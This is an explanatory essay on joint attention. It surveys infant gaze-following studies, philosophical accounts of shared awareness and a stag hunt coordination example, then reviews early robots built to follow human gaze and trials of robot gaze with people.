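# Joint attention between artificial agents, and between machines and people, as a means of coordination

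## What joint attention is and why it helps two parties coordinate

Joint attention is the state in which two parties attend to the same thing and both are aware that they do. Developmental psychologists began using the term in the 1970s for something infants start doing with adults towards the end of their first year. Philosophers, linguists and roboticists took it up later, largely because people who attend to a thing together seem to talk about it and act on it together more easily.

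In a simple case, a father and his one-year-old daughter sit at a table with a toy duck at the far end. He looks at the duck. She sees his head turn, looks the same way and finds it. Then she looks back at his face, he smiles, and they both turn to the duck again. If he now says "duck", she has a fair chance of attaching the word to the right object. If he starts to reach, she can guess what he is reaching for.

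Psychologists have often used one name for everything in that exchange, which has caused much confusion. When the daughter turned towards the duck, she was gaze following, which means turning to look where someone else is looking. Gaze following needs only one active party, because a person can follow someone's attention without being noticed, as Battich, Fairhurst and Deroy note in *Coordinating attention requires coordinated senses* (2020). Parallel attention is attending to the same thing without knowing that the focus is shared, as when two neighbours watch the same street accident from separate windows, each unaware of the other. Mutual gaze is two people looking at each other, as the father and daughter did, and it doesn't require an object. Joint attention began only with the look back and the smile, which gave each of them reason to think the other also knew they were both attending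 to the duck.

The father initiated the episode and the daughter responded to it. Researchers test initiating and responding separately because a person may be better at one than the other. According to *Sensorimotor accounts of joint attention* (Maye, Isern-Mas and colleagues, 2017), autistic children can often respond to another person's bid for attention but have more trouble making one. Joint attention also doesn't strictly require sight. A blind child can join a parent's attention by feeling the parent's hand on the toy, though probably at a later age than a sighted child.

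### When infants start to follow gaze

Experimental work on joint attention began with a short report by Scaife and Bruner (1975), *The capacity for joint visual attention in the infant*. It tested whether infants would look the same way when an adult turned to look left or right. About 30% of infants aged two to four months did, as did 38% of those aged five to seven months, most of those aged eight to ten months, and all of those aged eleven to fourteen months.

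Some later writers took the figures for the youngest infants as evidence that humans can read gaze almost from birth. Deák (2015), in *When and Where Do Infants Follow Gaze?*, considers those figures uninterpretable because each infant had only two trials and nobody measured how often infants of that age look to one side anyway. Later experiments with faces on screens also seemed to find gaze following in very young infants, but Deák offers a simpler explanation, that the infants follow motion. In one experiment, the pupils of the face slid left to the centre, so that the face ended up looking straight at the infant. The infants then looked further to the left, in the direction of the movement and away from anything the face could be looking at.

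Deák's own test rewarded infants for following a researcher's cue. The infant sat on the mother's lap among six monitors, three on each side, while the researcher looked at one of them, pointed at it, or did both. If the infant looked at the correct monitor, it soon played a clip of moving toys or animals. At four months, the infant's first look went to the correct monitor on 4% of the trials in which the researcher only looked. At nine months the figure was 29%, compared with 13% for any given monitor when the researcher gave no cue, and at twelve months it was 41%. Deák concedes that the clips may not have appealed to four-month-olds. But Tang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a later longitudinal study, with no reliable following until after six months and slow improvement from seven to twelve months.

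One-year-olds follow gaze, but much less reliably when there are six places to look than when there are two. Engineers who later built robots based on this research took on both gaze following and the argument about how infants learn it.

### What the infant has to understand

Developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello has long argued that these turns of the head reflect infants' growing understanding, around their first birthday, that other people have goals and choose what to look at in pursuit of them. The infant understands that the adult is looking at the duck on purpose, whereas a simpler animal might use the adult's head only as a cue to where to look. Tomasello's *Joint attention as social cognition* describes two phases of this development. Infants follow and direct adults' attention in the months before their first birthday, and in their second year they take part in longer bouts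 of joint attention as they learn their first words.

Joint attention helps children work out what words refer to. When a parent says a new word in a room full of toys, the word could name any of the toys, a colour, or an action. If parent and child are already attending to one thing together, and the child can tell that they are, the child can rule out most of these meanings. Infants point both to use a partner and to share with one. An infant may point at a toy to get it or to make the adult look at it, and only the second is a bid for joint attention. In the first case, as Tomasello and colleagues (2007) put it, the adult is a tool for obtaining the object; in the second, the object is a tool for obtaining the adult's attention.

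Tomasello builds on this to explain cooperation. Carpenter (2009), drawing on joint work with Tomasello, uses the term shared intentionality for the skills and motivation to share goals, intentions and other mental states, and treats it as the foundation of joint action. The reasoning is roughly that if two people know they are both looking at a half-built tower, they can both adopt the goal of finishing it and then divide the work. Without that shared attention, neither could count on the other having the same goal.

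A 2003 experiment by Tomasello and Haberl gives some support to the claim that one-year-olds keep track of what a partner has experienced. A child and an adult played with two new toys in turn, then the adult left and the child explored a third toy with an assistant. When the adult came back, looked at all three toys and asked excitedly for "that one", the children tended to choose the toy that was new to the adult. In follow-up experiments with infants in their second year, Tomasello and colleagues varied how the adult had come to know the first two toys, and the results depended heavily on whether adult and child had attended to them together. The evidence that joint attention helps with language is more mixed. It probably helps people learn words, but some autistic people and people with Williams syndrome learn them without it, and people with Down syndrome often have the skill without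 the vocabulary one would expect from it.

Some researchers doubt that infants need to understand that much. Maye and colleagues describe a dispute between rich accounts, which require both parties to be mutually aware of their shared focus, and lean accounts, which explain the coordination through low-level links between the two parties' bodily movements.

The best evidence for the lean view comes from Chen Yu and Linda Smith's *Joint Attention without Gaze Following* (2013), in which one-year-olds and their parents wore head-mounted eye trackers while playing with three toys at a table. Infants spent only 12% of the time looking at the parent's face, while parents spent 37% looking at the infant's. Yet they looked at the same toy at the same moment 33% of the time, or 42% if one ignores very brief glances away. The infants managed this by watching hands. One or both partners held a toy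 for 93% of the session, and people look at what they handle, so an infant who watches the parent's hand ends up looking where the parent looks without needing to look at the parent's eyes.

In *Multiple Sensory-Motor Pathways Lead to Coordinated Visual Attention* (2017), Yu and Smith examined the steps of this process in 34 pairs with children about 12 or 18 months old. They counted a bout of joint attention whenever both partners looked at the same toy for at least half a second, and recorded who looked first and what the other did before joining.

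| Who joined the other's focus | Looked at the partner's face first | Followed the partner's hand |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler, after the parent had looked | about 10% of bouts | about 40% of bouts |
| Parent, after the toddler had looked | about 70% of bouts | about 22% of bouts |

Parents and toddlers alike took about 0.6 seconds to follow a partner's hand to a toy and about 1.3 seconds when they looked at the partner's face first. The difference is unsurprising, since following gaze requires looking at the face, estimating its direction and then shifting the eyes again, whereas a hand on a toy marks the toy directly. Pairs spent about 40% of the session looking at the same toy, against a chance level of 12%. Around half of the bouts that parents led fit neither route by the published percentages, although Yu and Smith put the remainder at roughly 30%, so hands explain only part of how pairs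 came to look at the same toy.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that infants coordinate mainly by reading eyes. They are weaker evidence about awareness, because Yu and Smith measured two people looking at the same toy, and this measure cannot separate parallel attention from joint attention. Parents looked at the child's face before most of the bouts they joined, though, so in many bouts at least the parent was probably keeping track of the child. Gaze can also still help when hands are available. Caruana, Inkley and colleagues (2021), in *Gaze facilitates responsivity during hand coordinated joint attention*, had pairs of people direct each other by pointing in virtual reality, and found that seeing the partner's gaze helped the responder.

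### Does awareness require common knowledge?

The strictest account of what it takes for both parties to be "aware" that they share a focus uses common knowledge, an idea the philosophers David Lewis and Stephen Schiffer worked out around 1970. As Battich and Geurts (2020) put it in *Joint attention and perceptual experience*, a fact is common knowledge between A and B if A knows it, B knows it, A knows that B knows it, B knows that A knows it, and so on without end. On this view, A and B jointly attend to a cake if it is common knowledge between them that each is attending to it.

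In Lewis's account, common knowledge does not require anyone to think an infinite number of thoughts, which nobody can do, least of all a one-year-old. The levels are a chain of implications, and people need not work through them one by one. They need only a finite situation that supports the whole chain. Suppose two people sit face to face in good light with a cake between them, and each takes the other to have normal eyesight and normal sense. Any question about who knows what about whom then has the same answer at every level. Battich and Geurts regard the objection that common knowledge requires infinite thinking as mistaken, though they do not defend the common-knowledge view as a whole.

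That reply does not address a second objection, that even a few levels of "she knows that I know" seem too much for an infant. Tomasello describes the infant as attending to the adult's attention to the infant's own attention to the object, and so on, but adds that the infant does not reason this way explicitly. Laing (2026), in *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, objects that this leaves unclear what reasoning this way implicitly would be.

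John Campbell, another philosopher, proposes to do without the levels. He treats joint attention as a basic kind of experience, one that can't be broken down into anything simpler. When you and I look at the cake together, your presence as a fellow attender is part of how I experience the cake. Battich and Geurts reply that calling the experience basic does not get rid of the levels. If I perceive the cake as something you are jointly attending to, and joint attention involves your perceiving me in the same way, then I perceive the cake as something you perceive as attended to by me, and the series starts again. Laing reports a different worry, that Campbell never explains what is missing when two people watch each other in secret.

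Joint attention requires more than each partner knowing what the other is attending to, as an example from Peacocke (2002), in *Joint Attention*, shows. Two people stand on either side of a thick pane of glass, and each wrongly believes that it is a one-way mirror through which he can see without being seen. An animal wanders into view, and both look at it. Each sees the other looking at the animal, so each knows that they share a focus. But each believes that the other doesn't know this, because he thinks he himself is unobserved.

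Peacocke's positive proposal has three parts. First, both people attend to the object. Second, both are aware that their attention is open to the other's view, meaning that whenever one notices something about this attention, the other can notice that they have noticed it. Third, both are aware that this whole state of awareness exists. The third part refers to itself, so a finite state of mind can replace the endless list. Critics such as Carpenter and Liebal find this definition as demanding for a one-year-old as the list was.

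Several recent writers instead explain joint attention through communication. On their view, the smile between father and daughter is part of what makes their attention joint, whereas the other views treat it as a sign that their attention is already joint. Siposova and Carpenter's *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge* (2019) argues that researchers have been giving one name to several different processes, and sorts these into four levels: monitoring, common, mutual and shared attention. Monitoring can be as one-sided as watching where a stranger looks, while in shared attention the partners communicate about what they both see. But, as Laing stresses, if a look is a message in the full sense, the infant must recognise that the adult intends her to recognise an intention, which is hardly simpler than common knowledge. Laing therefore argues that a less demanding kind of communication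 is enough, in which people capture and direct one another's attention, as they do when they make eye contact.

Readers interested mainly in cooperation can ignore the part of the dispute that concerns infants. Adults, robots and programs might meet any of these definitions or none. For cooperation, a further layer of awareness matters only if it would change what either partner does, and we can use a small game to work out whether it would.

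### The stag hunt

Two hunters, Ann and Ben, each choose between hunting a stag and picking berries. Catching a stag takes two people. Each cell below gives Ann's payoff, then Ben's.

| | Ben hunts the stag | Ben picks berries |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts the stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann picks berries** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither hunter has a reason to cheat, because catching the stag together is the best outcome for both. But each needs to be confident enough that the other will hunt. If Ann thinks Ben will hunt with probability p, hunting brings her 5p on average, while berries bring her 1 for certain. Hunting is better only if 5p is greater than 1, so p must be above 20%. The threshold rises if a failed hunt brings a loss. If a lone hunter lost 5 instead of getting nothing, Ann would need 5p − 5(1 − p) to exceed 1, so p would have to be above 60%.

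Now suppose that stags are hard to spot. A hunter who has seen one thinks there is only a 15% chance that the partner has seen it too, and a hunter who has seen nothing picks berries. Suppose Ann and Ben have both seen the stag, but neither knows that the other has. This is parallel attention. Ann can expect at most 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 from hunting, which is less than the 1 she gets from picking berries, so she picks berries. Ben does the same, and each gets 1 when hunting together would have earned each of them 5.

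Suppose Ann sees Ben staring at the stag, but he doesn't notice her looking. She now knows that he has seen it, but he still thinks there is a 15% chance that she has, so he will pick berries. If Ann thinks this through, she will pick berries too, so following his gaze gains her nothing. The hunters also pick berries in Peacocke's pane-of-glass case, where each knows that both have seen the stag but believes that the other doesn't know this, and so expects the other to pick berries. The same reasoning applies at every further level of knowledge about what the other knows, as long as the hunters believe that the chain stops there. Eye contact over the stag removes the reason for doubt because each hunter sees the other see.

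The result in this example depends on the 15% figure. If each hunter had put the chance at 50%, and expected any partner who saw the stag to hunt it, both would have gone after it without exchanging looks. Real people also tend not to reason so many steps ahead. Seeing the stag together makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. The hunters also need some reason to expect each other to hunt the stag, because if each expects the other to pick berries, both are still right to pick berries.

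Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game*, had four-year-olds play a version of this game with an adult. The two sat beside each other at three sloping tubes with holes near the lower end. A plain sticker rolled down each outer tube, and a player could save it by plugging the hole with a wooden block. Occasionally, better prizes for both players rolled down the middle tube, which had a larger hole that took both players' blocks to plug. Each player had only one, so a child who tried for the better prizes alone lost everything. A barrier hid where the partner put her block, and a teddy bear supposedly asleep in the room discouraged talking.

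When the better prizes appeared, the adult either just watched them or also looked at the child, raised her eyebrows and smiled. On the first such round, 19 of 23 children cooperated by trying for the better prizes after the look and smile, compared with 11 of 23 when the adult had only watched the prizes, a difference of about 35 percentage points.

It is harder to say which part of the glance had this effect. The adult who looked and smiled gave the child evidence that both had seen the prizes, but she was also friendlier and may have seemed to be proposing something. Siposova and colleagues' *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children* came closer to separating these explanations. In its stag hunt with five- to seven-year-olds, the partner looked at the child in both conditions, but the look was communicative in only one. Communicative looks led children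 to expect cooperation, and children who had received one protested when the partner then failed to cooperate, as if she had broken a promise. Siposova's thesis, *Attending and knowing together*, accordingly ranks levels of attention partly by the obligations they can support. If that is right, much of the benefit comes from the commitment the look conveys, and a partner that merely displayed what it was attending to would provide only some of that benefit.

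### Learning agents and attention weights

Much of the later work replaces the hunters with artificial agents, most of which use reinforcement learning, meaning they learn by trial and error to collect more reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of a small grid with a stag and some berries on it. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into a probability for each possible action. The agent picks an action according to those probabilities, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward over time become more likely. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, so the policy is trained to increase the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯, where γ is slightly below 1.

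An agent can learn only from what it has tried, so early in training it has to explore, often by acting partly at random. This can make joint hunting hard to learn in a stag hunt. In the two-choice game above, a partner who chooses at random hunts half the time, so hunting still yields 2.5 on average, compared with 1 for picking berries. But on a grid, where both agents must reach the stag together, two beginners might succeed in only one attempt out of twenty. Hunting then yields only 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 on average, so both agents learn to pick berries long before they could find out what a joint hunt is worth. Researchers later rewarded agents for attending to the same things, in a grid-world stag hunt among other tasks, hoping to make such coordination more frequent.

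"Attending" has a technical meaning for these agents. Many neural networks contain a component that scores each part of the input for its relevance to the current computation, then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weight on part i is usually exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all the parts, where s is the score. For example, three patches of an image with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then adds up the information from the patches in those proportions and passes the result on. The full set of weights over an image is called an attention map, and it can be drawn as a heat map that looks much like a record of where a person has been looking.

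The resemblance between human gaze and an attention map is partly misleading. A person's eyes point at one place at a time and take a fraction of a second to move, whereas an attention map covers the whole input at once, and a single network may compute dozens of maps for the same picture. A large weight also doesn't guarantee that the patch determined the action, since earlier layers may already have mixed in information from other patches.

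The largest difference for coordination is that people can see signs of each other's attention. The daughter could follow her father's gaze because his head and eyes moved, and Yu and Smith's toddlers could follow hands. An agent's attention weights are numbers inside its network, which its partner can't access unless a designer shares them or the agent's movements happen to reveal them. Two agents can therefore both put most of their weight on the stag while neither has any information about the other's weights. This is parallel attention, the condition in which Ann and Ben went home with berries.

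## Robots built to follow and direct gaze, 1998 to 2006

Robot builders took up joint attention in the late 1990s partly because a robot that could tell what a person was looking at might learn from people with no training in robotics, much as children learn from their parents. A working robot would also test psychologists' theories, because a theory has to be specific before anyone can build a machine from it. Scassellati (1999), in *Imitation and Mechanisms of Joint Attention*, gives both reasons for a project on Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Joint attention was a step towards what Scassellati (2001), in *Foundations for a Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, calls a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and perceive.

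Scassellati started from a theory by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, which divides joint attention among four modules. One detects eyes and where they point, and another attributes goals to things that move by themselves. A third uses the output of both to link the observer's attention to the other person's, and the fourth predicts what that person will think and do. The theory was too vague to program, so Scassellati replaced the modules with four behaviours that an experimenter could check one at a time.

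### Four stages for a humanoid robot

| Stage | What the robot should do | What Cog could do by 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | Find a person's eyes, tell whether they point at the robot, and look back | Find the face and eyes |
| Gaze following | Work out where the person is looking, find the object there, and look back at the person | Nothing yet |
| Pointing to request | Stretch an arm towards an object so that a person fetches it | Reach for an object it could see |
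| Pointing to show | Point so that a person looks at something | Copy a person's nod or shake of the head |

Cog had two cameras in each eye, one with a wide view of about 110 degrees and one with a narrow, detailed view of about 20 degrees. To find a face, the program searched the wide image, mainly in places where something had just moved. It laid a template of 16 regions over each place and made 23 comparisons between the regions, such as whether the left forehead was brighter than the left temple. The more comparisons matched the pattern expected of a face, the more likely the place was to contain one. The robot then turned its eyes to the face, using a table of eye movements it had learned in an hour and a half of practice, and cut out a picture of the person's eye from the narrow image. In 140 trials with seven people, it got a picture containing an eye 131 times. Two of the nine failures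 came from mistaking part of the background for a face, and the other seven from an inaccurate eye movement or from the person moving.

Cog could capture an image of an eye, but to detect eye contact it would also have needed to locate the pupil within the eye and work out how the head was turned. Scassellati was still working on both, so even the first stage was incomplete.

The pointing stages were further from being built. Scassellati described infants' first pointing as little more than a reach for something too far away, which infants do just as readily when nobody is watching. An adult who takes the reach as a request and hands over the object teaches the infant when the gesture works. Scassellati therefore began with reaching. Cog looked at a target, turned its eye position into an arm movement, watched where its hand ended up and corrected the next attempt. After about three hours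 it could reach for things it saw, but its reaching did not yet serve as a request.

Children point to show someone something only when there is somebody to see it. Scassellati thought they learned to do this by imitation, and as a first step he had Cog copy head movements. Cog nodded when a face moved up and down, and shook its head when a face moved from side to side. It did the same for stuffed animals because its face detector accepted their faces too, so it was still far from being able to tell whether anyone was there to be shown something.

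### From a head angle to an object

Most later robots attempted the gaze-following stage. This is difficult because a person's head or eyes indicate only a direction, and the robot has to identify which object the person is looking at.

If a robot's estimate of the direction of a person's head is wrong by an angle e, the estimated line of gaze misses a target at distance d from the person by about d × tan(e). At two metres, an error of 5 degrees moves the line about 17 centimetres to one side, and an error of 10 degrees moves it about 35 centimetres. Several objects on an ordinary table could lie within that range.

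Suppose two candidate objects are both two metres from the person. A grey box lies 2 degrees from the estimated line, or about 7 centimetres, and a red ball lies 6 degrees from it on the other side, or about 21 centimetres. If the robot's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, an object at angle a from the line scores exp(−a²/2s²). With s at 5 degrees, the box scores 0.92 and the ball 0.49. Going by direction alone, the robot should estimate the chance that the person is looking at the box as 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.49), or about 65%.

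The robot can also use salience, or how much a thing stands out from its surroundings through colour, pattern or movement. If people look at bright red things three times as often as at dull grey ones, the robot should triple the ball's score, to about 1.5. The ball then becomes the better guess, at about 61%. But if the robot could read head angles with a standard deviation of only 2 degrees, the box would score 0.61 and the ball 0.01, and the box would be the better guess, at about 95%, even after tripling the ball's score. Salience therefore matters most when the robot is bad at reading head angles. A robot that relies heavily on salience will often pick the wrong object when someone looks at a dull thing beside a bright one.

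Hoffman, Grimes and colleagues (2006), in *A probabilistic model of gaze imitation and shared attention*, built a calculation of this kind into a pan-and-tilt camera. Their program combined the probability of each gaze direction with a map of how salient each part of the scene was, then chose the most probable object. This was more accurate than using gaze direction alone. The program also learned which objects a particular person tended to look at, so its guesses improved over repeated sessions. This learning makes a high success rate weaker evidence of gaze following. If someone looks at the red ball nine times out of ten, a robot that always picks the ball will be right 90% of the time without following the person's gaze.

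Distance is a separate problem because a line of gaze may pass through several objects. In principle, the robot could judge distance from how far the person's eyes turn inwards. For eyes 6 centimetres apart, the angle between the two lines of sight is about 1.7 degrees for an object two metres away and 1.1 degrees for one at three metres, so the robot would have to measure it to within about half a degree. Scassellati planned to start by having the robot look along the line from the person's face and stop at the first thing that stood out, a cruder method that infants seem to use at around nine months. In Lau and Triesch's *Learning gaze following in space* (2004), a model infant instead learned which head poses went with which positions in space, and used depth perception to choose between the remaining candidates.

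### Learning from looks that may be wrong

Yukie Nagai and colleagues at Osaka University wanted a robot to learn gaze following for itself. In their 2002 version, a caregiver told the robot after each attempt whether it had looked at the right object. Infants probably manage without such feedback, so the group then tried to remove it. *How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?* (Nagai, Hosoda and Asada, 2003) describes the resulting model. The robot, a pair of cameras on a head that pans and tilts, faces a caregiver who looks at one of several brightly coloured objects.

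1. The robot looks at the caregiver's face and stores a small picture of it, 30 by 25 pixels.
2. It turns towards an object. Early in training it usually chooses the most salient object in view.
3. If an object ends up near the centre of the camera image, a small neural network learns from the trial. It adjusts its connections so that the same picture of the face, with the camera at the same angle, will in future produce a movement closer to the one the robot has just made. If nothing ends up near the centre, the network learns nothing.
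4. The objects move to new random positions and the robot tries again. As training goes on, the network increasingly decides where the robot turns, and salience decides less often.

The model scores an object's salience by adding up its colour, texture and movement, each multiplied by a weight. In the experiments only colour had a nonzero weight, so the robot selected the largest bright patch. "Near the centre" meant within a sixth of the image's width. The camera's view was about 36 degrees wide, so this allowed an error of roughly 6 degrees, or 21 centimetres for an object two metres from the robot.

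The network learns from every trial, even when the caregiver and robot were looking at different objects, so many of its training examples are wrong. *Emergence of Joint Attention through Bootstrap Learning* (Nagai, Hosoda and colleagues, 2004) uses a small example to explain why the network can still learn the right thing. The example has three positions, two of which hold an object at any time. It assumes that the caregiver and robot independently choose which object to look at, and that every combination of choices happens once for each pair of positions.

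| | Robot looks at 1 | Robot looks at 2 | Robot looks at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caregiver looks at 1** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Caregiver looks at 2** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Caregiver looks at 3** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two can look at different positions only if both positions hold an object, which happens in just one of the three pairs. They can both look at position 1 whenever it holds an object, which happens in two of the pairs. The caregiver's head pose therefore coincides with the right position twice as often as with either wrong one, even though neither is trying to match the other.

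With five objects the useful signal is much weaker, because at first only about one look in five lands on the caregiver's object. A network of this kind usually learns roughly the average movement in its examples. If the wrong looks are spread evenly to the left and right, they cancel out, and the network learns to turn only about 3 degrees towards an object that is 15 degrees away. *Emergence of Joint Attention based on Visual Attention and Self Learning* (Nagai, Hosoda and colleagues, 2003) describes an earlier experiment in which the method worked with one object. With five objects, when the robot looked at the caregiver's object only as often as chance, the network did not learn well enough to follow gaze.

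Nagai and colleagues tried to solve this by handing control to the network gradually. Once the network turns the camera even slightly to the correct side, the robot finds the caregiver's object more often, so more of the later lessons are correct and the network improves further. In simulation with five objects, the robot's rate of looking at the caregiver's object rose from about 20% to more than 85% over 500,000 learning steps. In samples taken early, midway and late in training, the rates were 28%, 72% and 89%. They then put the trained network into the real robot, which found the right object in 17 of 20 trials and missed only slightly in the other three.

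These are good results for a robot that nobody corrected, but the conditions were easy in some ways. The simulation used 125 recordings of the real robot facing a caregiver, and the robot had a template of the caregiver's face from the start, so we can infer little from the figures about how it would do with a stranger. Nagai and colleagues call the outcome joint attention, but they measured gaze following, since a trial succeeded whether or not the caregiver noticed where the robot looked. The robot and caregiver also had no shared task after looking at the same object, so the experiment didn't test whether looking at it together would help them with one.

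Nagai and colleagues also argue that the robot develops as infants do. Early in training, it mostly succeeded with objects that were already in view when it looked at the caregiver's face. Later it could also find objects outside that view by turning a little, consulting the network again and turning further until an object was in the centre. Nagai and colleagues compare this with infants between 6 and 18 months, who learn to follow gaze to things in front of them before they will turn round to look for something. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the timing of the robot's progress depended partly on the timetable for handing over control, which the researchers had chosen because it worked best in preliminary runs.

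### Learning from reward

Deák and others in San Diego thought that infants follow gaze because it leads them to things they like. Fasel, Deák and colleagues (2002) suggested that preferences present early in life and fairly simple learning might be enough to produce gaze following, and that different settings in the same learning process might hinder it in autistic children. Carlson and Triesch turned the idea into a reinforcement learning model. *Gaze following* (Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues, 2006) describes the model at length.

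The model needs only what *Gaze following* calls a "Basic Set" of ingredients, none of them specific to reading gaze. The infant finds some sights more interesting than others, loses interest in what it has been looking at for a while, and learns to repeat actions that bring reward. It also has a caregiver who tends to look at interesting things. If the infant did not lose interest, it might look at the caregiver's face forever.

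For example, suppose a toy is in one of ten places and the caregiver looks at it 60% of the time. An infant who looks at random finds the toy in 10% of attempts, while one who looks where the caregiver's head is pointing finds it in 60%. If seeing the toy gives a reward of 1, the average rewards are 0.1 and 0.6 per look. After each look, the infant updates its estimate V of the average reward for that kind of look to V + α(r − V), where r is the reward it just received and α is a small number such as 0.1. After enough looks, the estimates settle near 0.1 and 0.6, and the infant comes to follow the caregiver's head. If the caregiver looked around at random, both averages would be 0.1 and the infant would have no reason to follow.

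In this account, learning depends largely on the caregiver's habits. Nagai's robot depended on them less, since it could learn from a caregiver who chose objects at random, provided the robot itself tended to look at objects. In both cases, the learner acquires a link from the caregiver's head pose to a movement of its own. Hoffman and colleagues' program instead calculates how likely it is that the person is looking at each object. A robot could use that result to name the object or hand it over, as well as to turn its head.

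Psychologists have since tested a prediction drawn from work with robots. Nagai's group later trained a robot with social reinforcement, and it learned to follow gaze from side to side before up and down. *Infants learn to follow gaze in stages* reports that six-month-olds did neither, while infants of 12 and 18 months followed gaze only from side to side. *New evidence for learning based accounts of gaze following* likewise found 12-month-olds more accurate in the horizontal direction. This supports the learning accounts more strongly than a general resemblance in stages does, because the prediction came first and the leading rival theories gave no reason to expect a difference. The match is still only partial, because the robot went on to follow gaze vertically and even the 18-month-olds had not begun to. Infants may also follow gaze sideways first simply because sideways head turns are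 easier to see.

### What the robots still lacked

Kaplan and Hafner (2006) review these machines critically in *The challenges of joint attention*. They complain that roboticists were using the term "joint attention" for quite different things, most of them forms of looking at the same object. The paper defines joint attention as a collaboration between two agents with intentions, who each aim to attend to the same aspect of the world and are both aware of this coordination. It lists four abilities that joint attention requires.

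| Ability | What it involves | Examples of progress by 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting attention | Tracking what the other is attending to | Nagai's robot learned to follow a person's gaze |
| Directing attention | Getting the other to attend to something, for instance by pointing | A robot called Robovie made eye contact and pointed at objects |
| Social coordination | Taking turns, switching roles and playing routine games | Simulated robots evolved to take turns when the designers selected for it |
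| Understanding intentions | Treating the other as having goals, and plans for reaching them | Nothing that Kaplan and Hafner found satisfactory |

Kaplan and Hafner concluded that no system had yet achieved true joint attention, either between a robot and a person or between two robots. They may have overstated what some robots could do, since they credited Cog with eye contact, though in 1999 Scassellati was still working on how it could tell where an eye was pointing. Infanoid came closer to covering several abilities at once. It could track faces, reach and point, and look back and forth between a face and an object. But its designers had programmed these skills by hand, and Kaplan and Hafner wanted to know how such abilities could develop together.

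Kaplan and Hafner's definition rules out both parallel attention and one-sided gaze following. In their hardest case, two robots look at a toy bunny and each has information that the other is looking too, but one robot's goal is to play with the bunny, while the other is only drawn to its colour. They say this is not joint attention, because the robots are attending to different aspects of the toy.

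That last requirement seems too strict. Two people can be fully aware that they are both looking at a cake when one is hungry and the other is admiring the icing, and it would be odd to say they don't share attention to it. The difference does matter for cooperation, as it did in the stag hunt, where eye contact alone didn't settle whether the partner would hunt. But it is simpler to treat the partner's goals as a separate question.

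Konno (2019), in *Mechanisms of intentional joint visual attention*, doubts that the robots had a goal when they shifted their gaze. If a designer wires the sight of a turned head directly to a camera movement, the result is a reflex. In Konno's view, the kind of learning used in Nagai's and Triesch's models doesn't change this, because the goal is used only to judge a movement afterwards and never causes one. Konno's alternative is a robot that recalls an object when it sees someone's gaze, then searches until it finds something that matches. However, when people tried both this robot and one that followed gaze directly, many felt intention behind the movements of both, and they reported no significant difference between the two.

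A robot with a goal of this kind could still lack joint attention, since it might search for the right object without registering whether anyone had noticed. One could test for this awareness by hiding the robot from the caregiver while keeping the caregiver in the robot's view. Nagai's trained robot would make the same movements, because its network's only inputs are the image of the face and the camera angle. It reliably finds what a person is looking at by following the direction of their gaze. A caregiver who watched it turn would know that both were looking at the same object, but the robot would not have that information, so any sharing of attention would be on the caregiver's side.

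Following a person's gaze would be enough for some tasks. A robot that passes a surgeon whichever instrument the surgeon looks at needs to identify the instrument, but it makes little difference whether the robot can tell that the surgeon has noticed. In a stag hunt like Ann and Ben's, however, following Ben's gaze gains the robot nothing unless it can also tell that he has noticed.

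## First trials of robot gaze with people, 2001 to 2016

Early trials of gazing robots mostly tested whether people liked them. People usually did, but they did not always think the robots did their jobs better. *Investigating joint attention mechanisms through spoken human–robot interaction* (Staudte and Crocker, 2011) describes two examples. In a 2001 trial by Kanda, Ishiguro and Ishida, people enjoyed a robot more when it moved its gaze but rated its performance lower. In a 2005 trial by Sidner and colleagues, people judged a robot less reliable when it moved its gaze or head.

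A robot's gaze could make a task faster or more accurate, make the robot's speech easier to understand, or only make the robot seem friendlier and more capable. Researchers can detect the first two effects by timing people and counting their errors. Questionnaires measure what people thought of the robot, but they are weak evidence that the work went better.

### Teaching a robot three buttons

Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, measured task performance. Each participant faced Leonardo, a humanoid robot that could recognise simple phrases but not speak. The task was to teach Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons by pointing and talking, check that it knew them, and then have it switch them all on. Leonardo ran on its own, whereas in many experiments of the time a hidden person operated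 the robot, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Leonardo therefore made real mistakes, missing some pointing gestures and mishearing some phrases.

With one group, Leonardo looked at whatever the person pointed to and followed the person with its gaze. It also shrugged and looked puzzled when it did not understand, and it blinked and shifted its posture between actions. With the other group, it looked straight ahead except just before it pressed or pointed to a button, and it nodded or shook its head only in answer to a direct question. Breazeal and colleagues analysed the videos of 18 of the 21 participants, nine in each group.

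| Errors in the session | Average time, expressive robot | Average time, robot looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 64 s | 82 s |
| 2 to 4 | 119 s | 184 s |
| 5 or more | 118 s | 401 s |
| All sessions | 101 s | 175 s |

Breazeal and colleagues report no significance test for these times, and the overall gap depends on very few people. The reported averages are consistent only if two of the nine people with the robot that looked ahead took about 400 seconds each. The other seven averaged about 111 seconds, close to the expressive group's 101. Leaving those two out would be unfair, because the robot's cues were meant to prevent long runs of uncorrected errors. The averages also imply that six of the nine people with the expressive robot had two or more errors and still finished quickly, compared with four of nine in the other group who had that many errors. But with groups this small,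 one or two people whose accents the speech recogniser couldn't handle could have produced much of the difference.

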